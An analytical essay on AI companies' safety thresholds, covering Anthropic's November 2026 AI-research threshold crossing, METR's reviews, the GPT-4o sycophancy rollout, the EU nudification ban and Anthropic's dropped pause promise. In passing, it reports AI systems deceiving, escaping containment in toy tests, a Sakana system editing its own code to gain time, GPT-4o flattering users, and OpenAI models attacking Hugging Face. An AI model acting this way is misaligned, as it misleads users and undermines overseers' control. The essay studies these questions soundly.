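Under the July version, a company would also meet the threshold if its models could replace "our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" for no more than five times what those employees cost. A year earlier, a model would have met AI R&D-4 if it could do the work of one beginner.

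### The crossing in November 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) put the acceleration from AI at less than twofold. METR read a private version that stated this less confidently. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) quotes that version as saying "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

From figures in the private report, METR calculated a factor of 1.97. In Anthropic's ninefold example, that would mean growth of about 76-fold in a year instead of 81-fold, a difference that no existing test could reliably detect. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models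 had not.

METR also studied Anthropic for eleven weeks with access to internal data. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence was an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In Anthropic's example, the ends of that interval would mean 27-fold and about 470-fold growth in a year.

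Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. METR suggested that either Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low or other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI.

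Readers could not check much of this, because Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. The scores of public models would not have settled the question either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that they are consistent with a single jump at Claude Mythos followed by a return to the old pace, and that only the scores of unreleased models rule this out.

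As it prepared to sell shares to the public, Anthropic warned investors in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Eight days later it announced that it had met it, citing "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold by itself, according to a system card from the day before the announcement. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that the system card and the announcement are compatible, since the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the direction of Anthropic's research.

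The policy allowed for this by covering a doubling that Anthropic observes or expects. That is sensible, because benchmarks show an acceleration only after the research behind it is finished. Anthropic had told investors on 2 November that it had noticed one such acceleration only afterwards. But outsiders can check an expectation less easily than a test result, and Anthropic did not give the size or timing of the acceleration it expected in the filing.

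### What the crossing triggered

Anthropic had linked several plans to this threshold:

- ambitious research on security against the best-resourced attackers
- logs of all critical AI development, which AI would search for threats from people and from other AI systems
- systematic tests of Claude's behaviour, including study of its internal workings
- an internal method of finding jailbreaks that outperforms all the participants in its public reward programmes
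- Risk Reports on this work, with outside review

Some of this was under way before the announcement. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company completed its goal for finding jailbreaks on 6 October. As with the biological safeguards, an early threshold had given staff something to prepare for. But Anthropic had grown sceptical that it could move its work to isolated networks within one or two years, even though it thought powerful AI might arrive in that time.

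The threshold did not automatically require Anthropic to slow down. The company had promised to delay development only in narrow circumstances, for example if it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have an equally capable model.

It is also unclear whether the November announcement made outside review compulsory. The policy requires Anthropic to obtain a full review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold. But Anthropic based its announcement on future models and a trend, and had said that Mythos 5.2 did not qualify. It could therefore accept that it had met the threshold while holding that the rule applied to none of its models.

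The mild consequences help explain why Anthropic could announce the crossing. Under the old policy, the same announcement could have committed it to safeguards it did not know how to build. A threshold with lighter consequences may produce more honest reporting, but other people then have to act on the report.

The announcement did draw some response. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) carried an Associated Press report on METR's findings. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) noted a Financial Times report on the crossing and criticism from the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter. The institute was already alarmed, so its reaction is little evidence that the announcement changed anyone's mind.

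### Keeping promises that nobody wrote

Michael Dickens offers a remedy for thresholds that move in *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*. He proposes that developers behave as if they had written if-then commitments a few years ago, and that they now do whatever they would have promised then. His imagined list from 2020 calls for a pause if an AI system:

- seems deceptive or misaligned, or pretends to share its makers' aims
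- breaks out of containment in a toy example
- shows some ability to act as an agent

Dickens thinks models have now done all of these things, or nearly. He concludes that companies should pause at least until safety researchers agree on the right precautions and developers have fully implemented them. He accepts that people could dispute whether models reached these milestones, but argues that a developer should stop when a system looks potentially dangerous, without waiting for certainty.

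Fixed thresholds protect against drift and motivated reasoning, and the proposal would extend that protection to dangers for which nobody set a threshold in time. But nobody committed to Dickens's list in 2020, and anyone who writes a 2020 commitment today knows what models have done since. They can choose conditions that models have already met or, if they are less worried, conditions that none has met. The third item would also have stopped development over tools that can browse a website for their user. People in 2020 might have agreed to that, but they would have been guessing about systems they had never seen. Anthropic's self-replication threshold was a real commitment from 2023, and the company concluded within 13 months that it was too low.

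Commitments that companies wrote down avoid the problem of hindsight, and AI R&D-4 is the obvious one to examine. If Anthropic had kept it, the company would have had to show that its models were far enough below the level of a junior researcher, or else explain in detail how it was containing the risk. Showing that the models were far enough below that level would have been difficult by August 2026, when, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's best task-based tests no longer distinguished between its models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported on 20 November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure.

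Keeping AI R&D-4 would therefore probably have forced Anthropic to publish a case for safety months before November. If it could not have made that case, its old policy would have required it to stop. This requirement made the commitment valuable to critics such as Dickens and so burdensome to Anthropic.

### The Lemoine effect

People may stop caring about a threshold even if the developer never moves it. *The Lemoine Effect*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, names this problem after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was ridiculed for saying that the company's LaMDA model was sentient. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the first alarm about AI always comes from the most easily alarmed person, when the technology is still too weak to justify it. Others correctly dismiss the alarm, which makes the issue hard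 to raise again even after the technology improves.

In fiction, a machine that claims to have feelings has crossed a "bright red line". They argue that real models first crossed a "dull reddish-brown line", making such claims by imitating what people write, and that companies got used to ignoring them. They think the same is happening with deception and attempts to escape. Their examples include a research system from Sakana AI that tried to change its own code to give itself more time. They don't claim that these systems were dangerous.

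This is a cry-wolf effect that arises because the first alarm, which is false, concerns a weak capability with the same name as the strong version that comes later. The tornado studies give some reason to doubt that people stop listening so easily. Yudkowsky and Soares offer examples of warnings that led to no action, but no evidence that earlier dismissals caused the inaction, since the world might have done nothing about those incidents anyway.

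If the effect is real, it is a strong argument against thresholds that name a behaviour without specifying a degree. A condition such as "the model deceives people" or "the model tries to escape" will first be met in some trivial form. Two of the three conditions on Dickens's list have this weakness, and the third requires only "some degree" of agency. A threshold set at a doubled rate of progress has less of this problem, because a small acceleration does not meet it.

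Redefining a threshold can make the effect better or worse. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that people are right to dismiss the first alarm, so a developer that refused to revise its threshold would be insisting on a warning it knew to be false. But if it deletes the threshold, it teaches people that the whole concern was mistaken. It can avoid both errors by keeping the early threshold with a mild consequence and stating in advance what crossing a stronger threshold will trigger.

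Anthropic came close to this in October 2024, when crossing the self-replication checkpoint would still have led to more tests and faster preparation. But in February 2026 it removed AI R&D-4, which left no threshold between ordinary research assistance and a doubling of AI progress. The company acknowledged in the new policy that it might be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding consequences. The July version, which Anthropic still listed as current on 2 December 2026, repeats the suggestion but doesn't add any.

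## Harms that no threshold named

Anthropic had already included a doubling of AI progress as a danger in its policy, so it could argue about how to define one. Critics of fixed thresholds also worry that listing some dangers draws attention away from others. OpenAI's 2019 list of possible misuses of GPT-2 left out probably the most disruptive one, mass-produced content made for money. To prove that the list had this effect, critics would also have to show that it made people worse at noticing or acting on what it omitted.

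### Radiologists and the gorilla

The best-known evidence comes from medicine. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (2013), Drew and colleagues asked 24 radiologists to search five sets of CT scans for lung nodules, which are small abnormal growths. The researchers had added a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, to the last set. Twenty of the 24 did not see it, although eye tracking showed that more than half of those 20 had looked straight at it.

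This alone is weak evidence about lists, because everyone in the study was looking for nodules. No comparison group read the scans without a particular target, so nobody can tell how many radiologists would have seen the gorilla if they hadn't been looking for nodules. Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, reviewed 14 papers on such oversights and concluded that most do not clearly show that misdirected attention was the cause.

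One experiment in their review does have the right comparison. Surgeons and surgical residents watched a video of an operation in which a swab was visible near the edge of the picture and a suture in the centre. Some had to count the movements of two instruments, while others just watched. Only 8 percent of those counting noticed the swab, compared with 47 percent of those who just watched. About nine in ten in each group noticed the suture.

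Directed search can also help people find what they are looking for. Another study in the review used brain scans of 60 patients known to have lesions. Radiologists doing a routine reading found lesions in 65 percent of the patients. Two radiologists told to look for that kind of lesion found at least one in 92.5 percent of patients, on average.

Combining the two results gives a rough idea of the trade-off. Suppose a list raises the chance of catching a listed problem from 65 to 92.5 percent, a gain of 27.5 points, and lowers the chance of catching an unlisted one from 47 to 8 percent, a loss of 39 points. If all the problems are equally serious, the list helps overall only when

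share of problems on the list > 39 / (39 + 27.5) ≈ 0.59.

If the unlisted problems are as easy to see as the suture, almost any list is worth having. These numbers come from two unrelated tasks and cannot be applied to AI, but they show why people using a helpful list can still miss problems that aren't on it.

It is uncertain whether looking for one problem makes people miss others. In another study, doctors read abdominal scans after learning that the patients were donating either a liver or a kidney. They searched the relevant organ more thoroughly, but the number of abnormalities they found did not differ significantly between that organ and the other.

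Unlike a single reader of scans, a company can assign other people to look for risks that aren't on its list. Hults and colleagues suggest something similar for hospitals, with a further review by people who have different expectations or goals. Whether a company's list crowds out other risks therefore depends on how the company divides its staff and money, and on whose concerns can stop a release.

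### A flattering update to ChatGPT

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic, meaning overly agreeable. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

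OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. It ran automated tests of mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness before launch, along with safety tests that could block a release. The safety tests mostly concerned harm by malicious users, though OpenAI also checked answers on subjects such as suicide and health. For models that might be at the frontier, it tested whether they could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. It also tested for hallucination and deception, but mainly to track progress. Its researchers were studying emotional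 reliance on the model, but that work was not yet part of the launch process.

Expert testers came closest to catching the problem when some of them said that the model felt slightly off. But the automated test results looked good and a small trial group of users seemed to like the update, so OpenAI released it, which the company later called "the wrong call".

OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, so they had not overlooked it as the radiologists overlooked the gorilla. The former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler told Fortune (2025) that the company's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, had a whole section against sycophancy. But concern about sycophancy was not enough to stop a launch.

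OpenAI's system of tracked risks may have contributed to that. The company admitted that its review of general behaviour was "less robust and formalized" than its review of those risks. But the update would probably have gone out even if OpenAI had never listed biological weapons or cyberattacks as tracked risks. The user data supported release, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the listed risks had taken staff away from work on sycophancy.

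After the rollback, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was a proxy measure or testers' impressions. It planned an early trial for users willing to give feedback, and said it would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

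The promise to heed testers could help with problems that nobody has yet written a test for. But a defender of fixed thresholds could fairly answer that discretion failed in April, when OpenAI's decision-makers overrode a warning. A maximum sycophancy score, set beforehand, would have been harder to override.

### Sexualised images and the AI Act

When the EU's AI Act became law in 2024, its list of prohibited practices did not include tools that make sexual images of real people without their consent. In 2026 xAI's chatbot Grok produced such images, causing "global outrage" (Brussels Signal, *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules*, 2026).

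In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a bill that would, among other things, delay parts of the Act. Members of the European Parliament used the bill to propose the missing ban, according to the Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock and bans nudification tools* (2026) reports that the amending law appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and that the ban has applied since 2 December.

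The ban covers realistic sexual or intimate images, video and audio of an identifiable person who has not explicitly consented, as well as child sexual abuse material. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (Law Society of Ireland, 2026) explains that the ban applies to systems sold for making such material and to those sold without reasonable measures to prevent it. It can therefore apply to a general chatbot such as Grok, even though nobody designed it to undress people. Regulators will have to interpret "reasonable" case by case, so the new item on the list is not a rigid line.

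Lawmakers had thought about the harm. The original Act required people who publish deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial, although a label does little for the person in the picture. A separate EU directive, also from 2024, gave member states until June 2027 to criminalize publishing sexual deepfakes without consent. Both measures dealt mainly with publication and left the tools for making deepfakes available.

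The Act's compute threshold could not have filled that gap, because an app that makes fake nudes does not need a very large model. The damage also falls on many victims one at a time, so it is not the single disaster that laws such as California's describe. Legislators' interest in catastrophe may have delayed action on these images, but there is no direct evidence that it did, and they had taken up the subject in other laws.

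Once people were outraged, the Act's existing list of prohibitions may have sped up the response. Violations already carried heavy fines, and Parliament only needed to add two items to the list. Michael McNamara, one of the members who led the negotiations, said in the European Parliament's *AI Act* that he was proud Parliament had "fought for the ban".

Listing the harm has not yet stopped it. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ apps but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular sites were still accessible in the EU on the afternoon the ban took effect. The tenth, which appeared to be down, was subject to Estonian law. The ten sites had drawn more than 38 million visits in October, over six million of them from the EU. Lena Schilling, an Austrian member of the European Parliament, compared an unenforced ban to "a speed limit without speed cameras". The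 Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they are preventing the spread of such tools. A single day is too short to test enforcement.

### Cyber operations in Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's October 2024 policy said that cyber operations would "require significant investigation", as quoted in the forum post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*. The policy committed the company to keep studying the capability but set no threshold for it. Version 3.0 removed that commitment on 24 February 2026. Williams and Freund found no explanation in the new policy and suggested that Anthropic might have come to think such risks were unlikely to be catastrophic. Six weeks after the change, the company announced Claude Mythos Preview and withheld it from the public because of its hacking skills.

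If Williams and Freund are right about the reason, the judgement now looks poor. But Anthropic had kept watching the risk, and withholding Mythos was a stronger response than it had given to any risk on its list. Anthropic also states in its policy that it considers non-catastrophic risks important and addresses them through its usage rules and its research on AI's effects on society. Mythos is therefore evidence against the idea that a company will neglect whatever it leaves off its list.

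OpenAI had listed cybersecurity as a risk since 2023. In August 2026, when it could not rule out that Astra had reached its Critical level, it too restricted its model. OpenAI and Anthropic both acted on the same kind of danger, though only OpenAI had a threshold for it.

Anthropic might have started work on cyber safeguards earlier if it had set a cyber threshold in 2024. The ASL-3 standard had given its engineers an early start on safeguards for biology, but in late May, by its own account, the company still had none strong enough for cyberattacks. A threshold would not necessarily have been enough, since OpenAI had one and was still tightening its security rules as Astra approached that threshold.

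The omission also left outsiders with nothing to enforce. Anthropic could have released Mythos to everyone in April without crossing any threshold in its own policy. The company has revised the policy three times since the announcement. Its published reasons for the April and May revisions do not mention cyber operations, and the thresholds in the July version concern chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned systems, and automated research. Anthropic says it wants to keep the policy focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most. That is a reasonable aim, but it is hard to see why a capability serious enough to keep a model from general release should not qualify.

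### Protecting the weights

A company can also neglect parts of a risk that is on the list. Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, thinks ASL-3's requirement to protect model weights from theft had mixed effects. It made the company build up its security staff more aggressively, which he considers good, but it also directed much of their effort to a few measures, especially limits on how fast data could leave the company's systems.

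Karnofsky worries that Anthropic consequently made too few of the small, unglamorous improvements that make a company safer against all sorts of attackers. He still thinks the data limits were a fairly good bet, and he accepts some responsibility for having emphasised weight security. He similarly asks whether very strong protection against jailbreaks on a few subjects may be worth less than moderate protection on many.

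This is better evidence of crowding out than the other three cases, because the people working on the weights could have done the other work instead. But it is one insider's opinion, without figures, and Karnofsky was arguing for the policy that replaced the old one. ASL-3 also brought in extra security staff, so ordinary security may have been no weaker than it would have been without the standard. His concern applies mainly to thresholds that prescribe particular safeguards. A company that had promised to make theft unlikely, without specifying how, would have been freer to work on the weakest parts of its security.

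### Changing the list

Developers could respond by adding the missing risk, but they disagree about which risks are missing. On 15 April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the categories it tracked under its Preparedness Framework, saying it would handle it in other ways, including through the Model Spec. Ten days later it completed the GPT-4o update, which went against the Model Spec.

The old persuasion category would probably not have caught the problem, though the timing looks bad for OpenAI. The category covered a model's power to change people's beliefs, whereas the updated GPT-4o mostly agreed with what people already thought. OpenAI had also rated the original GPT-4o as Medium for persuasion in 2024, and only a rating of High or above would have prevented a release.

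Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when it added a threshold for harmful manipulation. The threshold covers models that someone could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm on a large scale. Two months later the company reported that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached any of its critical capability levels. The new threshold gives Google DeepMind a reason to keep testing for manipulation, but it probably wouldn't cover a chatbot that flatters people when nobody is trying to misuse it either.

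### Searching beyond the list

The EU's Code of Practice tries to avoid the problem by requiring signatories to search for risks beyond a fixed list. They must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must then look for others, including risks to public health, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and take account of incidents and near misses involving similar models.

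Such a search could have helped in two of the three cases. OpenAI's staff already knew about sycophancy and had discussed it, and a duty to consider further risks might have led them to test for it. The Code also requires signatories to assess the risk of cyberattacks, even if their own policies leave it out. Anthropic handles legal duties of this kind in separate documents, so risks missing from its voluntary list may still be assessed. The Code would do little about most nudification sites, because it covers only general-purpose models that pose systemic risk.

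It is still unclear how well the search works in practice. Companies send full reports to the EU's AI Office but do not have to publish them in full. The Commission's enforcement powers began only in August 2026, and there appears to be no public example yet of a company finding a new risk because of the duty. A developer could also nominally satisfy the duty with a long list of possible risks that nobody investigates.

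Incident reporting starts from harm that has already occurred, so nobody needs to have predicted the cause. An informal version worked quickly for sycophancy. OpenAI watched early use and users' feedback, and by the Sunday it was clear something was wrong. It could then replace the model for everyone at once, which no company can do with nudification tools that other people run.

Formal reporting is less open-ended, because the law has to define an incident. California requires reports only for events involving death, injury or catastrophic risk. A flattering chatbot or a fake nude would not normally qualify, and even the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July 2026 did not trigger a report. The EU's definition is broader and includes serious harm to health and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A broad definition will produce many trivial reports, but they take little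 time to read.

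## Anthropic's 2026 policy change: giving up the promise to pause

When Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026, it gave up the promise behind all its thresholds, which was to stop training or releasing models if its safeguards were not ready. It also dropped its plan to study cyber operations. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had worked full-time on the policy at Anthropic since January 2025 and had been pushing for the change for about a year.

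### The old promise and its exceptions

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, quotes the central sentence of the 2023 policy, under which Anthropic would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to comply with its own safety procedures. The version in force in 2025 still began by calling the policy Anthropic's "public commitment" not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

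The promise always had an escape clause. In 2023 the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic later made it much broader. From October 2024, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own systems, and press the US government to act.

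Anthropic could also revise the policy, and it had left the safeguards for its highest levels largely undefined. It had hoped that by the time it needed those safeguards, governments would see the danger and help with measures no company could take alone. In 2026 Anthropic concluded that governments were not doing this.

### What replaced it

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

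| | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready | Pause training or delay release | No general promise to pause |
| ASL-3 safeguards | Required | Anthropic keeps them whatever rivals do |
| Protection against state hackers | Expected at higher levels | A recommendation for the industry |
| Effect of rivals' conduct | Anthropic may lower its safeguards if rivals are careless | Anthropic adds stronger safeguards if rivals do, or if it has a clear lead |
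| Future safety work | Safeguards tied to capability levels | A public roadmap of non-binding goals |
| Overall account of risk | No regular report | A Risk Report every three to six months |

A Risk Report describes what Anthropic's models can do, how they might cause harm and how well the safeguards work, and estimates the overall risk. It also covers internal models if they could pose significantly more risk than the public ones. Anthropic may consider how much its models add to the danger that rivals already create. If it relies partly on that comparison to justify going ahead, the report must be approved by its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company.

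The roadmap sets goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, and Anthropic publicly grades its progress toward them. One goal is to publish proposals for a "regulatory ladder", rules that would become stricter as the risk increased. Anthropic calls the goals "ambitious, yet achievable" and accepts that missing them would reflect poorly on it, but it has not promised to stop work if it misses them.

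The policy requires outside review only when a report is heavily redacted and covers a very capable model. Karnofsky said the threshold should ideally be lower, but he thought a bad reviewer could do a lot of damage because Anthropic would find it hard to argue publicly about confidential details. Independent reviewers are also scarce, because many Anthropic employees have friends in AI safety and could become major donors to the nonprofits best qualified to judge the company.

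### Karnofsky's case against rigid commitments

Karnofsky's main argument is that a rigid commitment makes wrong decisions harder to take later only if the people who made it foresaw the future well. If they chose badly, it makes the right decision harder, and he thinks they often will choose badly in a field that changes this fast.

He wants as much risk reduction as possible for each unit of "business pain", partly because of how employees respond to rules that demand a lot of work for little benefit. They may satisfy the letter of such a rule and ignore its purpose, and they may come to resent safety work in general. Those who care most about safety may also spend their time on compliance instead of on more useful projects.

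Karnofsky's example of a goal that worked is protection against jailbreaks under ASL-3. It required cooperation among many teams with different managers and priorities, and all of them knew from the policy that the company wanted it done. The next levels did not have this effect. Anthropic's leaders thought its models might well reach them within two years, but Karnofsky saw no way to secure the weights against state hackers in that time without something close to a halt. Staff could gamble on long shots, or make gradual improvements and hope that they would not need the full standard soon. He compares this to running a 5K, where he gets a better time by trying to beat his own record than the world record.

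Karnofsky credits the success of the ASL-3 goal to everyone knowing that it was public and had the leadership's support, so that anyone who endangered it would meet resistance. But Anthropic would also have had to delay a model if it had missed the goal. Both incentives were present, so the ASL-3 case can't show which mattered more. The roadmap relies on internal resistance without the threat of a delay, so it will be a better test of whether that resistance is enough.

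### The incentive not to declare a crossing

Karnofsky also thought the promise was distorting Anthropic's view of its own models. Staff knew that if they declared a model had reached the next level for biological weapons or AI research, the policy would require a pause or slowdown that could be extremely damaging to the company. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the capability, or that safeguards were on track. He did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make any unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove it before it did.

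A simple example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose that declaring a crossing forces a pause that costs a company 100. If it denies the crossing and the truth comes out, it loses 200 in reputation and lawsuits. A company that considers only its own interests will declare the crossing only if it thinks the chance of exposure is above

100 / 200 = 50 percent.

If a declaration brings a loss of only 10, the company will declare whenever the chance that it has crossed the threshold is above 5 percent. The threshold is worded the same in both cases, but the company is far slower to admit crossing it when the consequence is heavier.

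Requiring Anthropic to show that a model was safely below the threshold was supposed to prevent this. But Anthropic also judged whether it had met that requirement, so the pressure could affect its argument for safety instead. Another remedy would have been to keep the promise to pause and have independent reviewers decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. Karnofsky considered such reviewers hard to find, and they would have faced the same ambiguous tests.

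### Whether one company should pause alone

Karnofsky objects to Anthropic pausing alone during the grey zone, which he expects to last a long time. He thought such a pause would "mostly be seen as crying wolf", make Anthropic look deluded, help its rivals raise money and recruit, and probably not lead to regulation. He also thinks a company's call for everyone to stop is more credible if the company is winning the race.

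This differs from the cry-wolf effect in the weather studies because Karnofsky expected people to dismiss even the first alarm if Anthropic could not show them the reason for it. The tornado interviews lend this some support, since many people counted a warning as a false alarm only if the forecaster had lacked good reason to issue it. A pause, however, is expensive. Critics could call the Mythos warning marketing because it cost Anthropic little, but they would find it harder to say the same of a company that stopped its main business. Williams and Freund thought a pause would have been a credible signal and could have prompted others to act.

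A comment by Roger Dearnaley under StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) gives some rough odds for the choice. Suppose Anthropic thinks advanced AI has an 80 percent chance of going well if Anthropic builds it first and 60 percent if a rival does. Suppose also that the chance rises to 95 percent if everyone slows down, and that a pause nobody joins hands the lead to a rival. If *q* is the probability that the others join, Anthropic should pause only when

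95*q* + 60(1 − *q*) > 80, or *q* > 0.57.

Karnofsky thought the real probability was low, so on these numbers he was right to oppose a binding promise. But this conclusion depends heavily on how much safer Anthropic is than its rivals, which the company is badly placed to judge. If a rival's chance of success were 75 percent, Anthropic should pause whenever *q* is above 0.25. Any developer that thinks it is more responsible than the others can use the same argument to keep going. One commenter on LessWrong objected that caution is a matter of conduct, so a careful company stops being careful if it moves as fast as a careless one.

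Karnofsky did not rule out a unilateral pause. He said he had written a private document on the circumstances that might justify one, but he was not confident that he could define them well enough for a commitment. Keeping the document private leaves Anthropic free to change its mind, but outsiders cannot tell if those circumstances arise and the company carries on.

### How much of a constraint was lost

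Chris Painter of METR told TIME that he was concerned about a "frog-boiling" effect. Without a threshold that could halt development, danger might rise slowly, with no single moment that sets off alarms. Mowshowitz thinks public goals make good behaviour more likely, but bind a company less firmly once it would rather do something else. Without the threat of having to stop, he expected Anthropic to invest less in the necessary precautions.

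Anthropic had never paused because of the promise. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, had set up a prediction market on whether the company's commitments would ever force it to pause, and the odds were near zero by the time of the change. Williams and Freund worried less than other critics about losing the promise, because they had already doubted that Anthropic would keep it and because the escape clause made it conditional.

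But the threat of a pause can affect a company's behavior even if the company never pauses. Anthropic finished its classifiers before it released Opus 4, perhaps because it would otherwise have had to delay the model. Version 3.0 kept the ASL-3 safeguards already in place but removed pressure to prepare for the more dangerous levels. If Karnofsky is right that no company could have met the requirements for those levels alone, that pressure was producing little useful work and might have led to dishonest assessments. Losing the pressure is a stronger objection to the change for requirements that Anthropic could have met, such as the written case for safety that AI R&D-4 would have triggered.

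Williams and Freund suggested some easy commitments that would have restored part of the constraint. Anthropic could have promised to assign a minimum number of staff to the roadmap's goals, or required its board to approve the release of any model above a certain capability. Neither commitment would have required Anthropic to make very accurate predictions.

### How firm the promise had been

Some critics agreed that the old policy had to be dropped but were angry about how Anthropic had presented it. Habryka called it "obviously unworkable" and thought that pausing because of it would have looked like self-sabotage. But he said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to a mast, like Odysseus passing the Sirens. Some had said they were ready to pause if they could not protect the model weights from state-backed hackers.

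Mowshowitz cites an exchange from the policy's early days. When someone complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read it. Hubinger now says he meant that the thresholds were clear, not that Anthropic would never change them. That is a fair reading of his reply, but a reader wondering whether to trust the company would hardly have inferred from it that Anthropic might remove the conditions when they became inconvenient.

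Other Anthropic employees have conceded more. Karnofsky accepts that the company was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. Drake Thomas, who supports version 3.0, wrote that the policy's early text and many employees' statements had made the commitments look much more ironclad than they were. He said this showed "pretty poor judgement" and included himself in the criticism.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, argued that Anthropic had used the promise to dismiss critics and to recruit people worried about safety. He said the promise had also helped the company argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more willing to regulate. Thomas agreed that the policy had played some role in recruitment, but said its purpose had been to make regulation more likely by testing commitments that governments could later adopt.

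One LessWrong commenter wrote that people had made career decisions because of the promise. Karnofsky thought there was probably some truth in this, but was surprised by how few specific examples he had seen. The lack of named examples is weak evidence against the claim, because few people want to say publicly that they took a job, or decided not to oppose a company, because of a promise it later withdrew.

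The escape clause is only a partial defence of the change. Anthropic did not invoke it in February, and it would have applied only if a rival had acted recklessly first. Mowshowitz points out that the new policy lets Anthropic be the first to reach a dangerous level. Karnofsky had considered keeping the old policy until Anthropic needed the clause, but he decided that using it would not alarm anyone and would teach other companies that they could drop a commitment as soon as keeping it hurt them. Changing the policy in advance was more honest, as Mowshowitz, Williams and Freund all acknowledged, but it did nothing for people who had relied on the original.

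Withdrawing a promise makes people doubt that a company will do what it says, whereas a false alarm may make them doubt its judgement about danger. Mowshowitz now wants Anthropic to say what it is "intending" to do and to stop using the word "committed". The change would make little practical difference, but using such language in 2023 would have spared Anthropic much of this criticism.

### Whether rivals would follow

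Eleven other companies had adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic, and many had used its policy as a model. Williams and Freund feared that some would treat version 3.0 as permission to weaken their own promises without adding anything like Risk Reports. Karnofsky had argued when the policy came out that no leading company would pause for long because of such a policy, so little would be lost if companies admitted it. He hoped they would copy the reports and roadmaps, and that outsiders would compare the results.

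There is little sign so far that companies in general are giving up such commitments. xAI removed its two numerical limits about four months later, but nothing connects its decision to Anthropic's, and OpenAI slowed its work in August under a threshold it had kept. It may be too early to tell, and a company that quietly decides not to make a new promise leaves no evidence.

The change may have weakened Anthropic's influence in another way. The company still recommends industry-wide standards that it will not commit to meeting alone, which one LessWrong commenter compared to preaching veganism while eating meat. Karnofsky granted that regulators might dismiss the recommendations as empty talk. He thought they might also conclude that they could not leave safety to companies, which he believed was true.

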